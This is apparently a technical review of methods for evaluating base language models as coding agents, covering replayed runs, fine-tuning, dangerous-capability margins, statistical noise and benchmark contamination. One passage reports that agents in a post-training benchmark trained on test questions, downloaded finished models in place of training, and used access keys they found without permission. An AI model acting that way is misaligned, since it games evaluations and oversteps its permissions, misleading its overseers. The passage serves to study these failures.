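### Taking over just before the fix

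Yu and colleagues give the base model far more help when they let it act. They replay a successful run up to the decisive step, which they also use for Decisive-Action BPB and Patch MCQ, and then give the base model three steps to finish the task. They repeat this up to 32 times per task and count the task as solved if any attempt passes the tests, even if its fix differs from the recorded one.

To get the base models to act, Yu and colleagues turned the agent's history into a plain transcript with labelled speakers and ended it with the label for a tool call. One model still wrote prose instead of a tool call 48% of the time, and in more than half of those cases it then invented a tool result or a user's message. When the researchers added a line saying that the investigation was complete and asking for exactly one edit, the model often just repeated the line.

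Writing the first characters of the action for the model helped, because prose no longer fitted as a continuation. On eight test cases, this raised the share of readable actions from 27% to 50% and the share of attempts that edited the code from 10% to 27%. Allowing longer outputs also helped, since 95% of outputs had reached the 512-token limit. Asking for a short plan before the action lowered the share of readable actions from 56% to 38%, because the plan gave the model more transcript to continue. In ASAP, the models think before every action without much trouble, so whether thinking helps probably depends on the layout of the text.

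The results with 16 attempts were as follows. One set of replayed runs came from DeepSWE and the other from SWE-bench Verified.

| Base model | DeepSWE, 120 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 98 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.3% | 72.5% |
| Hy3 Preview | 20.8% | 70.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.5% | 68.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 16.7% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.0% | 57.2% |
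| Nemotron 3 Super | 10.8% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 9.2% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.7% | 39.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.5% | 26.5% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved nothing from a cold start, comes first in both columns. Its earlier zero was therefore due to trouble with the interface rather than a lack of skill, at least for the part of the task that remains at the decisive step. The rank correlation with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified is 0.95 for the DeepSWE tasks and 0.99 for the others. More attempts don't always improve the ranking. With 32 attempts, the correlation for SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.91, because the strongest models solve more than 80% of the tasks and two of them tie.

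These correlations are a good reason to prefer this test for choosing a model to post-train, though they rest on only ten models. The test shows much less about how a model behaves. By the decisive step, another agent has found the bug and usually understood it, and the added line instructs the base model to stop exploring and edit. MiMo's main weakness in ASAP was moving from exploring to editing, so this test would hide it. The extra help also doesn't guarantee a higher score. Qwen3.5-35B solved 52% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in at least one of eight attempts from the decisive step, and 56% in eight ASAP runs with SWE-agent. The task sets differ, but three steps also give the model little chance to repair a mistake.

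Tests in a real environment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. One of Yu and colleagues' models scored zero when the shared server was overloaded and 35% when they ran it again. The server had rejected requests, and the program recorded each missing answer as an ordinary failed attempt. They now limit simultaneous requests and delete empty results from overloaded periods. An unreadable action also raises an error, because an agent program might otherwise take the empty reply to mean that the model had finished. Anyone whose base model scores zero should check for such faults before drawing conclusions about the model.

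## Fine-tuning first, and what the base score leaves out

A base model that can't operate a scaffold can learn to from examples. An evaluator can therefore train it a little before the test instead of adapting the test to it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of training examples, such as recorded agent runs, that contains none of the test tasks.
2. Fine-tune every candidate on these examples with the same settings.
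3. If the budget allows, put every candidate through the same reinforcement learning too.
4. Run every candidate several times on an ordinary agent benchmark, in the same scaffold.

Cursor used this design, including reinforcement learning, when it compared loss with reward, so unequal post-training couldn't distort the result.

### Choices, costs and an objection

The result may depend on the fine-tuning data. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) compared Qwen3-30B with AgentFounder-30B, a base model that had received further training on agent data. After fine-tuning on each of three datasets, AgentFounder outscored Qwen3 by an average of 5.75%, 6.13% and 6.45%. Scores varied considerably between datasets, so a team can compare two base models' scores only if it fine-tuned both on the same dataset. The ranking might be more likely to change between datasets if the two base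 models were unrelated.

The number of fine-tuning examples also matters. A model trained on a few hundred may still make format errors, while training on a very large set may teach every candidate so much that the differences between the base models shrink.

Supervised fine-tuning takes fairly little compute for a small model. Suppose 70,000 examples average 10,000 tokens each, and the model uses 3 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 9 hours on one H100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed. Long examples and memory limits could make this take several times longer. Testing the model three times on 500 tasks then takes 1,500 agent runs, and would take a similar number without fine-tuning.

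Reinforcement learning takes far more compute, because the model has to attempt tasks to learn. With 5,000 training tasks and 16 attempts at each, every checkpoint would need 80,000 agent runs before the test began.

Qin, Huang and colleagues avoided fine-tuning in their main tests, partly because they would have had to repeat it for every checkpoint and partly because it changes the model being evaluated. The second reason is decisive for a team that wants to know how a base model behaves now. It matters less to a team that will post-train the model anyway, since the fine-tuned version is closer to what that team will end up with.

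Fine-tuning can still hide a difference the team cares about. Suppose one checkpoint has seen agent runs in pre-training and a second hasn't. If the evaluator fine-tunes both on 70,000 agent runs, the second may catch up. The team would learn that the runs in pre-training made little difference after this fine-tuning, but not whether they had improved the first checkpoint before it.

### The same 70,000 examples for four models

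To check ASAP, Qin, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples, then ran each three times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Base pass@1 | Fine-tuned pass@1 | Gain in points | Base pass@8 | Fine-tuned pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.23% | 37.47% | 3.24 | 56.20% | 53.20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% | 2.75 | 46.60% | 37.60% |
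| Qwen3-30B | 7.38% | 19.60% | 12.22 | 24.20% | 31.80% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.12% | 18.70% | 11.58 | 23.00% | 31.60% |

All four columns of scores put the models in the same order. Four models would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because Qwen3-30B and Gemma are nearly tied in every column, and Gemma was slightly ahead when both ran as base models in OpenHands. The check also leaves out two of the six models from the main tests, GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2.5.

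The gaps between the models are more informative than their order. Fine-tuning cut Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Qwen3-30B by about two-thirds, from 14.5 points to 5. Its lead over Gemma shrank by about as much, while the gap between the two Qwen3.5 models hardly changed.

The most likely explanation is that much of the original lead came from familiarity with the interface. The pre-training data for both Qwen3.5 models seems to have included agent formats, so they had less to gain from learning the format. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B solved more tasks in three attempts than its base model had in eight. Trouble with the format could easily have hidden that much skill in the base model.

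The examples may also have taught Qwen3-30B and Gemma work habits, such as running the tests after an edit. These habits are a gain in skill, and the final scores can't separate them from learning the format.

The test conditions also changed. The base models had three borrowed steps and a hint when they got stuck, whereas the fine-tuned models apparently ran in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold. Qwen3.5-35B solved only 24% of a 100-task sample without borrowed steps, so its true gain from fine-tuning was probably closer to 13 points than 3. The other models' gains may also be understated by unknown amounts.

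An evaluator could learn more by repeating the test after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. If a gap closes within the first few hundred examples, while the share of valid tool calls rises to nearly 100%, it came mostly from unfamiliarity with the interface. A gap that remains after 10,000 examples is more likely to reflect skill.

### Forecasts from different amounts of fine-tuning

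Varying the amount of fine-tuning data can also help predict the abilities of models that don't exist yet. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly. With a few-shot prompt, weak models score at chance on some tests, and scores begin to rise only once pre-training loss falls below a certain level, which the researchers call the point of emergence. Fine-tuning on the task moves this point towards weaker models, and more data moves it further.

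They describe accuracy with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, E is the point of emergence, B is the accuracy of a model that can't do the task, and A is the slope after emergence. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The fit determines k, α and C. To forecast few-shot performance, the researchers set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

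Suppose models start to improve at a loss of 2.15 with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.05 with 1,000 and 1.95 with 100. Each tenfold cut in data lowers the point of emergence by 0.10, which is the simple case of α = 1. The forecast for a prompt with five examples is 1.95 − 0.10 × log₁₀(20), or about 1.82. A team whose best model has a loss of 1.90 would conclude that few-shot prompting won't work yet but will after a modest improvement.

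Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that were still at or near chance, then compared the forecasts with results from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence. For MMLU and GSM8K, the forecasts worked up to about four times the checkpoints' training compute, and for the other two tests, up to about twice.

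The researchers also used the method to forecast correctly which of two pre-training datasets would produce emergence on MMLU first. Data teams have to make this kind of choice between datasets. On APPS, a harder programming test where every Llama 2 model scored close to zero, the researchers forecast that emergence would need a version with about 325 billion parameters. No such model exists, so the forecast can't be checked.

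None of these tests involves an agent. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills. Later comparisons of base models as agents, such as the one with 70,000 examples, used a single amount of data and included no forecast. Repeating the method on agent tasks would be expensive, but it would be informative because early checkpoints so often score zero.

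### Whether agent scores should influence the choice of a base

Cursor doesn't use coding-agent benchmarks to choose a base model because reinforcement learning can greatly change long-horizon ability. It published no figures comparing how well agent scores and its other tests predict performance after training, but its results show how much training can add. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher on CursorBench than its base model, Kimi K2.5, while GLM-5 had led Kimi by only about 7. But if the same training would also have added 25 points to GLM-5, Cursor would have done better to pick GLM-5. Cursor's objection to agent benchmarks therefore holds only if training helps some models much more than others.

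A table from Qin, Huang and colleagues seems to contain an example. The gap between Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 on SWE-bench Verified was 3.5 points as base models and grew to 24.6 points after each developer post-trained its own model.

| | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
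| Submitted explicitly | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Made another valid edit after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Ended without a code change | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |
| Made a valid source edit | 70.0% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 96.3% |
| Tested its code | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Changed exactly the right files | 44.9% | 61.1% | 57.4% | 72.1% |

This seems to support Cursor. A team that saw only the scores of 34.2% and 37.7% would not have known that one of these models would end up so far ahead.

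But the comparison isn't a fair measure of what post-training did. The base models ran in ASAP, while the post-trained models ran in the original SWE-agent scaffold. The two developers also used different data and probably very different amounts of compute. The figure for post-trained Qwen also looks low, since Yu and colleagues list the same model at 69.2% on the same benchmark. Here it submitted its work in only about half of its runs, so it may have worked poorly with this scaffold. If 69.2% better reflects its ability, MiMo's lead may be closer to 5 points than 25.

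The largest changes after fine-tuning were that both models became much more likely to submit and about twice as likely to edit again after a failed test. Both base models already tested often, so testing had less room to increase.

Post-training also cut the share of MiMo's runs that ended without a code change to 1.6%. The base version solved 58% of the runs in which it changed any code. If that rate had stayed the same, MiMo would have solved about 57% of all runs after post-training. Having fewer runs without a code change therefore accounts for roughly half of its 36-point gain, and better changes account for the rest. By the same calculation, fewer such runs account for only about a quarter of Qwen's gain.

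The base models' logs show a difference that their scores do not, which is that MiMo often made no edits at all, while Qwen tended to write wrong fixes. MiMo's problem may be easier to train away. This is hindsight from two models, but it suggests that a team choosing a base model could learn more from how the candidates fail than from their final scores.

Qin, Huang and colleagues offer ASAP mainly for diagnosis, so their position is compatible with Cursor's. Cursor also wrote about half a year before ASAP came out, when most of the available agent scores were for models that someone else had already post-trained.

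Some measurements of a base model do predict its performance after reinforcement learning, but the choice of measure matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues found that across ten base models, Decisive-Action BPB, which measures the likelihood of the one action that completes a fix, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with scores after post-training. Averaging over every step of the run lowered the correlation to 0.92, and HumanEval had a correlation of −0.39 on the same models. However, these ten models ranged from weak to very strong, while Cursor had the harder problem of choosing among three strong ones.

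### Ability or reliability

How much we can learn from testing a base model also depends on what reinforcement learning does. It might mainly make the model more reliable at tasks it already solves occasionally, or it might let the model solve tasks it could not solve before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* takes the first view, because base models already find the correct answers when given enough attempts. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which trained models did better on a single attempt but, over many attempts, lost more correct solutions than they gained. On this view, a base model's rare successes show most of what training can achieve.

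Cursor reports a different pattern for Composer 2. During reinforcement learning, both its average score and its best-of-K score (the best result among K attempts) rose on held-out tasks. Cursor concludes that training increased the range of problems the model could solve, and didn't just make solutions it could already produce more likely.

The strength of this evidence depends on K. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and the base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving 60 of them and no chance of solving the rest. One trained model solves 55 of those 60 tasks 90% of the time and never solves any others, so it is more reliable on the 55 but can no longer solve the other five. Another trained model solves 70 tasks 80% of the time, including ten that the base model could never solve.

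| | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 21% | 60% |
| More reliable, fewer tasks | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| More tasks | 56% | 70% | 70% |

With four attempts, both trained models appear far more capable than the base model. It becomes clear that one of them has lost some ability only with 64 attempts. Under either view, we would expect best-of-K to rise at small K.

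MiMo's results leave the question open for the same reason. After post-training, it solved 74.0% of tasks on an average attempt, while the base version solved 59.4% in at least one of eight attempts. But the base score was still rising, by 8.8, 7.3 and 5.6 points with successive doublings of the number of attempts. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the base version might reach 74% with a few hundred attempts.

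On long tasks, the distinction between giving a model new abilities and making it more reliable matters less than the dispute suggests. By the compounding formula, raising a model's accuracy from 50% to 90% per step increases its chance of finishing a 30-step task from about one in a billion to 4%. Strictly speaking, the model has only become more reliable, since it could already take every step. But the base model's successes were too rare for anyone to find or use.

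Rare successes matter more to someone who can make many attempts and check them automatically. For example, an attacker with a program that recognises a working exploit could use a model that succeeds once in 500 tries.

### A base score as a lower bound

For a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, or how well to guard its weights, a low score from the base model is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone else might get stronger performance from the same weights with a better prompt, better tools or further training.

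In 2024, METR measured how large the difference can be. It tested agents on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, server repair and web research questions, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. The first three agents used the same simple scaffold with different versions of GPT-4. The only other difference was that the base model also got a prompt with a demonstration.

| Agent | Tasks solved |
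|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training (June 2023), simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model with METR's best additions | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training multiplied the score by six, about as large a gain as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own additions raised the score by another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. These additions included more tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step.

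The 5% is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two prompting the base model. The 8 points may also be less than a determined group could achieve, since METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which didn't offer reinforcement learning. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instructions and basic agent work before testing it for danger.

It also recommends a safety margin, which means the developer acts before the measured score reaches the level it considers dangerous. The margin allows for improvements that the developer's own staff might make before the next test, or that thieves might make with stolen weights. If the dangerous level is 50% and the margin is 10 points, the developer would need stronger safeguards at 40%. Gains like GPT-4's would take a base model from 5% to 38%, just below that threshold.

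METR tentatively suggested that it is hard to dramatically improve a model that has had competent post-training. Composer 2 gives some reason to doubt this when an organisation has the weights and a lot of compute. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, which its developer had already post-trained, and raised the score by 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The largest gain was on CursorBench, which is Cursor's own benchmark and resembles the tasks used in training. A margin based on METR's 8 points would have been too small on all three benchmarks.

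Even a post-trained model's score can understate what it could do. When Cursor tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks, which counted as failures. An assessor would have to test the model without the filters to measure its full ability.

More frequent tests allow a smaller margin, because less can change between them. Cursor already tests its models during reinforcement learning. To check a training step, it loads the new weights into a separate deployment and runs them with a fixed copy of the software its customers use. That works late in training, when the model can operate the scaffold. For earlier checkpoints, a developer would have to fine-tune the model first or use something like ASAP.

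### Agents that do the post-training

The margin also depends on who can post-train a model. Post-training used to require a team of specialists, but AI agents can now do part of the work. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no training data or starter code. The agents could use any method, as long as they didn't train on the test questions or substitute another model.

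In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3 4B on HumanEval. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions and began training on 203,178 examples. When the training timed out, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. After two successful rounds of training, Gemma's score rose from zero to 37%. The run took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in fees for Claude, plus up to about $30 for the GPU.

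By November 2026 the results were much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system of several agents that draws training strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. It changes one part of the training at a time to identify which changes helped. The table gives average scores over four base models, with the developers' own post-trained versions in the last column.

| | Base, no examples | Base, few-shot | Claude Opus 4.6, March | *TrainExplorer*, November | Developers' versions |
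|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of seven tests | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |
| Function calls (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |

In March, the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions. In November, *TrainExplorer* closed 72%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2% in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, so a special system wasn't essential.

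The comparison favors the agents because each of these models was trained for one test, while the developers' versions have to be good at many things. The base models are also small, with at most about 4 billion parameters, and none of the seven tests is a long agent task. These results therefore don't show that an agent could turn a large base model into a good software engineer in ten hours.

They do bear on base models that fail because of the interface. Agents act mainly by calling functions, and few-shot examples barely helped the base models write a function call. Ten hours of automated training raised their function-calling score from 1.5% to 92%. Their score on competition mathematics, which depends much more on skill, rose by only about 10 points. A zero score is therefore little reassurance if the base model failed because it couldn't call its tools.

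An assessor could use such agents to find out what a base model can be trained to do, but would have to check their work. Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions and others downloading a finished model instead of training the one they were given. Either would make a base model look far more capable than it is. Some agents also used access keys they found to generate training data without permission.

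## Checking whether a measure can be trusted

Most of the evidence for these measures is either a correlation across a few models or a score that rises between two checkpoints. An evaluator can check much of this evidence with short calculations, starting with the correlations because checking them needs no new data.

### Too few models

A correlation from ten models is only an estimate, and another ten models would give a different one. The usual way to put an interval around it is Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation r among n models into

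z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.80 and ten models, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 1/√7, or 0.38. The 95% interval for z is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.38, or 0.36 to 1.84. Converting these limits back to correlations gives 0.34 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

The table applies the formula to the main results. Rank correlations have slightly wider intervals than it gives.

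| Measure compared with agent scores | Models | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive-Action BPB (rank) | 10 | 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| *APTBench* software questions (rank) | 10 | 0.88 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| *PACE* on SWE-bench Verified (Pearson) | 14 | 0.61 | 0.12 to 0.86 |
| ASAP, before and after fine-tuning (Pearson) | 4 | 0.97 | 0.09 to 1.00 |
| HumanEval (rank) | 10 | −0.39 | −0.82 to 0.32 |

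The ASAP correlation comes from the pass@1 scores that Qin, Huang and colleagues published for four models. It is very high, but with only four models, the true correlation could be almost any positive value. The HumanEval interval includes zero, so the results from ten models don't establish that HumanEval ranks base models in reverse order.

Cursor compared loss with later reward at three checkpoints, and the formula divides by zero when there are only three. We can still calculate the probability of getting their order right by chance, which is one in six, compared with one in 24 for the four ASAP models.

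Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every model as independent. The ten models behind the *APTBench* figure come from seven developers, and three of the ten are Nemotron 3 models. If the ten are only as informative as seven unrelated models, the interval for 0.88 widens to between 0.38 and 0.98.

Trying many measures also makes a lucky result more likely. With ten models, a useless measure has a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.63. If a team tries 20 useless measures, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds that threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chosen measure therefore needs a second test on models that weren't used to choose it.

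A comparison of two measures should also use the same models for both. Qin, Xi and colleagues compared *APTBench* with general benchmarks such as MMLU, but their test of *APTBench* leaves out at least four of the 12 models in their analysis of general benchmarks, because those models' base versions aren't public. Some of the difference between the two sets of correlations may therefore be due to the different models.

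### Models that are too similar

The correlation between two scores depends on how much the models differ as well as on how closely the scores are linked. This could explain why MMLU looked uninformative among six models that scored between 86 and 88 on it, even though Ruan and colleagues predicted agent results well from standard benchmarks that included MMLU.

Suppose that across a very mixed group of models, MMLU scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.90 with scores on an agent benchmark. Each extra MMLU point goes with an average of 1.2 extra points on the agent benchmark, and individual models scatter around that trend with a standard deviation of 8.7 points.

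Now take six models spread evenly from 86 to 88. Their MMLU scores have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, which accounts for only 0.9 points of spread in agent scores. The scatter of 8.7 points is still there. The correlation falls to 0.9 / √(0.9² + 8.7²), or about 0.10, although the link between the two benchmarks hasn't changed at all. The general formula is

r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

where R is the correlation in the mixed group and u is the narrow group's standard deviation divided by the mixed group's (here 0.05).

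With that much scatter, six models would typically span about 22 points on the agent benchmark. So most of the 30-point difference that Qin, Xi and colleagues reported could appear even if MMLU predicted agent scores very well across all models. They also found that most correlations between general and agent benchmarks were negative. This isn't strong evidence that the true relationship is negative, because a sample of 12 models can easily show a correlation of −0.5 when the true correlation is zero.

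A measure looks more reliable when it is tested on models that vary widely in strength. Ruan and colleagues built their capability scores from base models in 21 families, and these models differed greatly in strength. In such a group, almost anything that improves as models get bigger will correlate with agent scores. A team choosing between two strong candidates needs to know how well a measure orders models with similar agent scores. It can drop the two strongest and two weakest models and recalculate the correlation, or check the ordering only for pairs whose agent scores differ by less than, say, ten points.

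A proxy measure cannot correlate strongly with an agent benchmark that barely separates the models. Cursor points out that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although broader tests such as Terminal-Bench separate them more clearly.

### Noise in an agent score

If a model solves 28% of 500 tasks in one run, its score has a standard error of √(0.28 × 0.72 / 500), or 2.0 percentage points. Eight runs on the same tasks would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points if all 4,000 attempts were independent, but they aren't, because the model will fail a very hard task every time.

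The published pass@k scores can be used to separate the effect of luck within a run from the effect of the choice of tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p, pass@2 minus pass@1 is (1 − (1 − p)²) − p, which equals p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. For Qwen3.5-35B in SWE-agent, pass@2 is 42.82% and pass@1 is 34.23%, so the variance averaged over tasks is 0.086. The other three models that solved between 16% and 38% of the tasks have almost the same average variance.

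With a variance of 0.087, the average of eight runs on each of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.087 / 4,000), or 0.47 points, if the tasks stay the same. For predicting how the model would do on 500 new tasks of the same kind, the standard error is 1.6 points, because the choice of tasks adds error. Extra runs barely reduce that added error.

A paired comparison, which compares two checkpoints on each task rather than by their average scores, removes much of the error from the choice of tasks. Suppose that in single runs both checkpoints solve 115 of 500 tasks, the earlier one alone solves another 25, and the later one alone solves another 46. Their scores are 28.0% and 32.2%. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference of 4.2 points has a standard error of 2.9 points and could easily be luck. In a paired comparison, only the 71 tasks on which the checkpoints disagree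 contribute to the difference, and the standard error is about √71 / 500, or 1.7 points, which puts the difference 2.5 standard errors from zero.

With eight runs, the evaluator calculates each task's change in success rate, then divides the standard deviation of the 500 changes by √500 to get the standard error of the average change. Qin, Huang and colleagues could do this because their runs match by task and by borrowed steps, but they report no intervals in their text or tables. The next table estimates the errors for the gains in the last third of each stage. It assumes a variance of 0.06 in the first two stages, where the model was weaker, and 0.087 in the other two. The last column also assumes that the true gain varies from task to task, with a guessed standard deviation of 15 points.

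| Stage | Gain in pass@1 | Standard error, same tasks | Standard error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.23 points | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.73 points | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 4.35 points | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.10 points | 0.66 | 0.94 |

A gain of less than about two standard errors could be luck. In both columns, the gains in stages 1 and 3 are larger than that, and the gains in stages 2 and 4 are smaller. Qin, Huang and colleagues list stage 4 among the stages where ASAP separates the two checkpoints especially clearly, but these estimates don't support that. Four times as many runs on the same tasks would halve the standard errors and could show whether the smaller gains are real, but that would take 16,000 runs per checkpoint.

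Comparing the sensitivity of ASAP with that of conventional benchmarks also requires dividing each gain by its noise. In stage 1, the conventional benchmarks' average rose by only 0.25 points, while ASAP rose by 2.23. But an average over many thousands of questions may have a much smaller error, so the 0.25-point gain could be a real change.

### Memorised fixes

A gain far larger than the noise can still come from a model having memorized the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that most of these studies use. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short piece of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and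 fix when given only the task's ID.

Memory also helped in ordinary runs. One task on the Django software requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark.

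Those tasks were almost impossible because the tests or descriptions were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark. A model without prior knowledge of the tasks might therefore struggle to score much above 84%. Base models score well below that, so for them the faults mostly add tasks that can't distinguish between models, unless one of the models has seen the answers.

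Contamination is especially a problem for a team comparing pre-training data. Suppose one candidate dataset has more public code, including the fixes to 25 of the 500 tasks. If the model's success rate on those tasks rises from 28% to 80%, its overall score rises by 2.6 points. The team may conclude that the dataset produces a better agent, when the whole gain came from answers in the training data.

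Memorisation can distort likelihood scores more than agent scores. A fix of 200 bytes and 60 tokens scores 0.39 bits per byte at a loss of 0.9 nats per token. If the model has memorised the fix, the loss is perhaps 0.05 nats per token and the score is 0.02. Memorising one fix in ten would lower the average by 9%, about as much as DeepSeek's reported improvement from one model to another. A model that has only partly memorised a fix may be unable to write it out, but will still predict it much better.

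Using private test material is the most direct way to keep tests out of training data. Cursor keeps replacing the tasks in its private CursorBench, and the third version involves more than twice as many changed files and lines as the first. However, outsiders can't check the tasks. OpenAI recommends having experts write test tasks privately, though it admits that this takes a lot of work. For material that has to be public, it suggests password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers filter a test out of their training data.

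Fresh material is easier to obtain. Qin, Xi and colleagues took their setup questions from the repositories of recent conference papers, and the same method will work on next year's papers. Fresh tasks can also reveal contamination in old ones. If a model solves 40% of 250 old tasks and 30% of 100 tasks that appeared after its training data ended, the gap is 10 points with a standard error of 5.5. That gap is suspicious but inconclusive, and the new tasks may be harder. Testing a second model whose training data ended before either set appeared would show how much harder they are.

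An evaluator can also rewrite a task so that the memorised answer is wrong. In the pager bug, the evaluator could require zero pages for an empty search instead of one, and change the test to match. A model that has memorised `max(1, ...)` would fail, but the task would be no harder for a model that reads the test failure. Rewriting takes effort because someone has to check that the new task is still fair and about as difficult.

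A replacement benchmark may be no better than the original. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, as a substitute. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 27% of them as broken, and human engineers flagged 34%. Some tests were so lax that incomplete fixes passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

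Epoch AI, a research group, rates the contamination risk of SWE-bench Verified as high and doubts that the benchmark's results carry over to closed-source code. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would also be useful for base models. If two checkpoints swap ranks on the cleaner subset by more than noise would explain, the original ranking probably reflects what they had memorised.

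### Signal and noise between checkpoints

Even with clean tasks and many runs, a model's score fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by 1.7 points over the model's last 30 checkpoints. If ASAP scores vary as much, some of the 2.23-point gain in stage 1 could come from which checkpoint the developers happened to test.

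Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference in score between any two models of similar training compute, divided by the average score. They define noise as the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of one run, also divided by the average.

Suppose models trained on three datasets score 40, 43 and 46, and the last five checkpoints of one run score 42, 44, 43, 45 and 41. The largest difference between the models is 6 points and the standard deviation between the checkpoints is 1.58, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 3.8 (both averages are 43 and cancel out). On the same questions, the models' BPB might be 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.0016 between checkpoints. The ratio is then 25, although the models differ less in BPB than in score, relative to the average.

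To test whether the ratio matters, the researchers used an existing collection of models, each trained on one of 25 datasets, and checked how often small models ranked two datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with this agreement, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. The next table compares the usual score with the BPB of the correct answer. Its last two columns show how often 150-million-parameter models ranked two datasets in the right order, which guessing would do half the time.

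| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, BPB | Right order, usual score | Right order, BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

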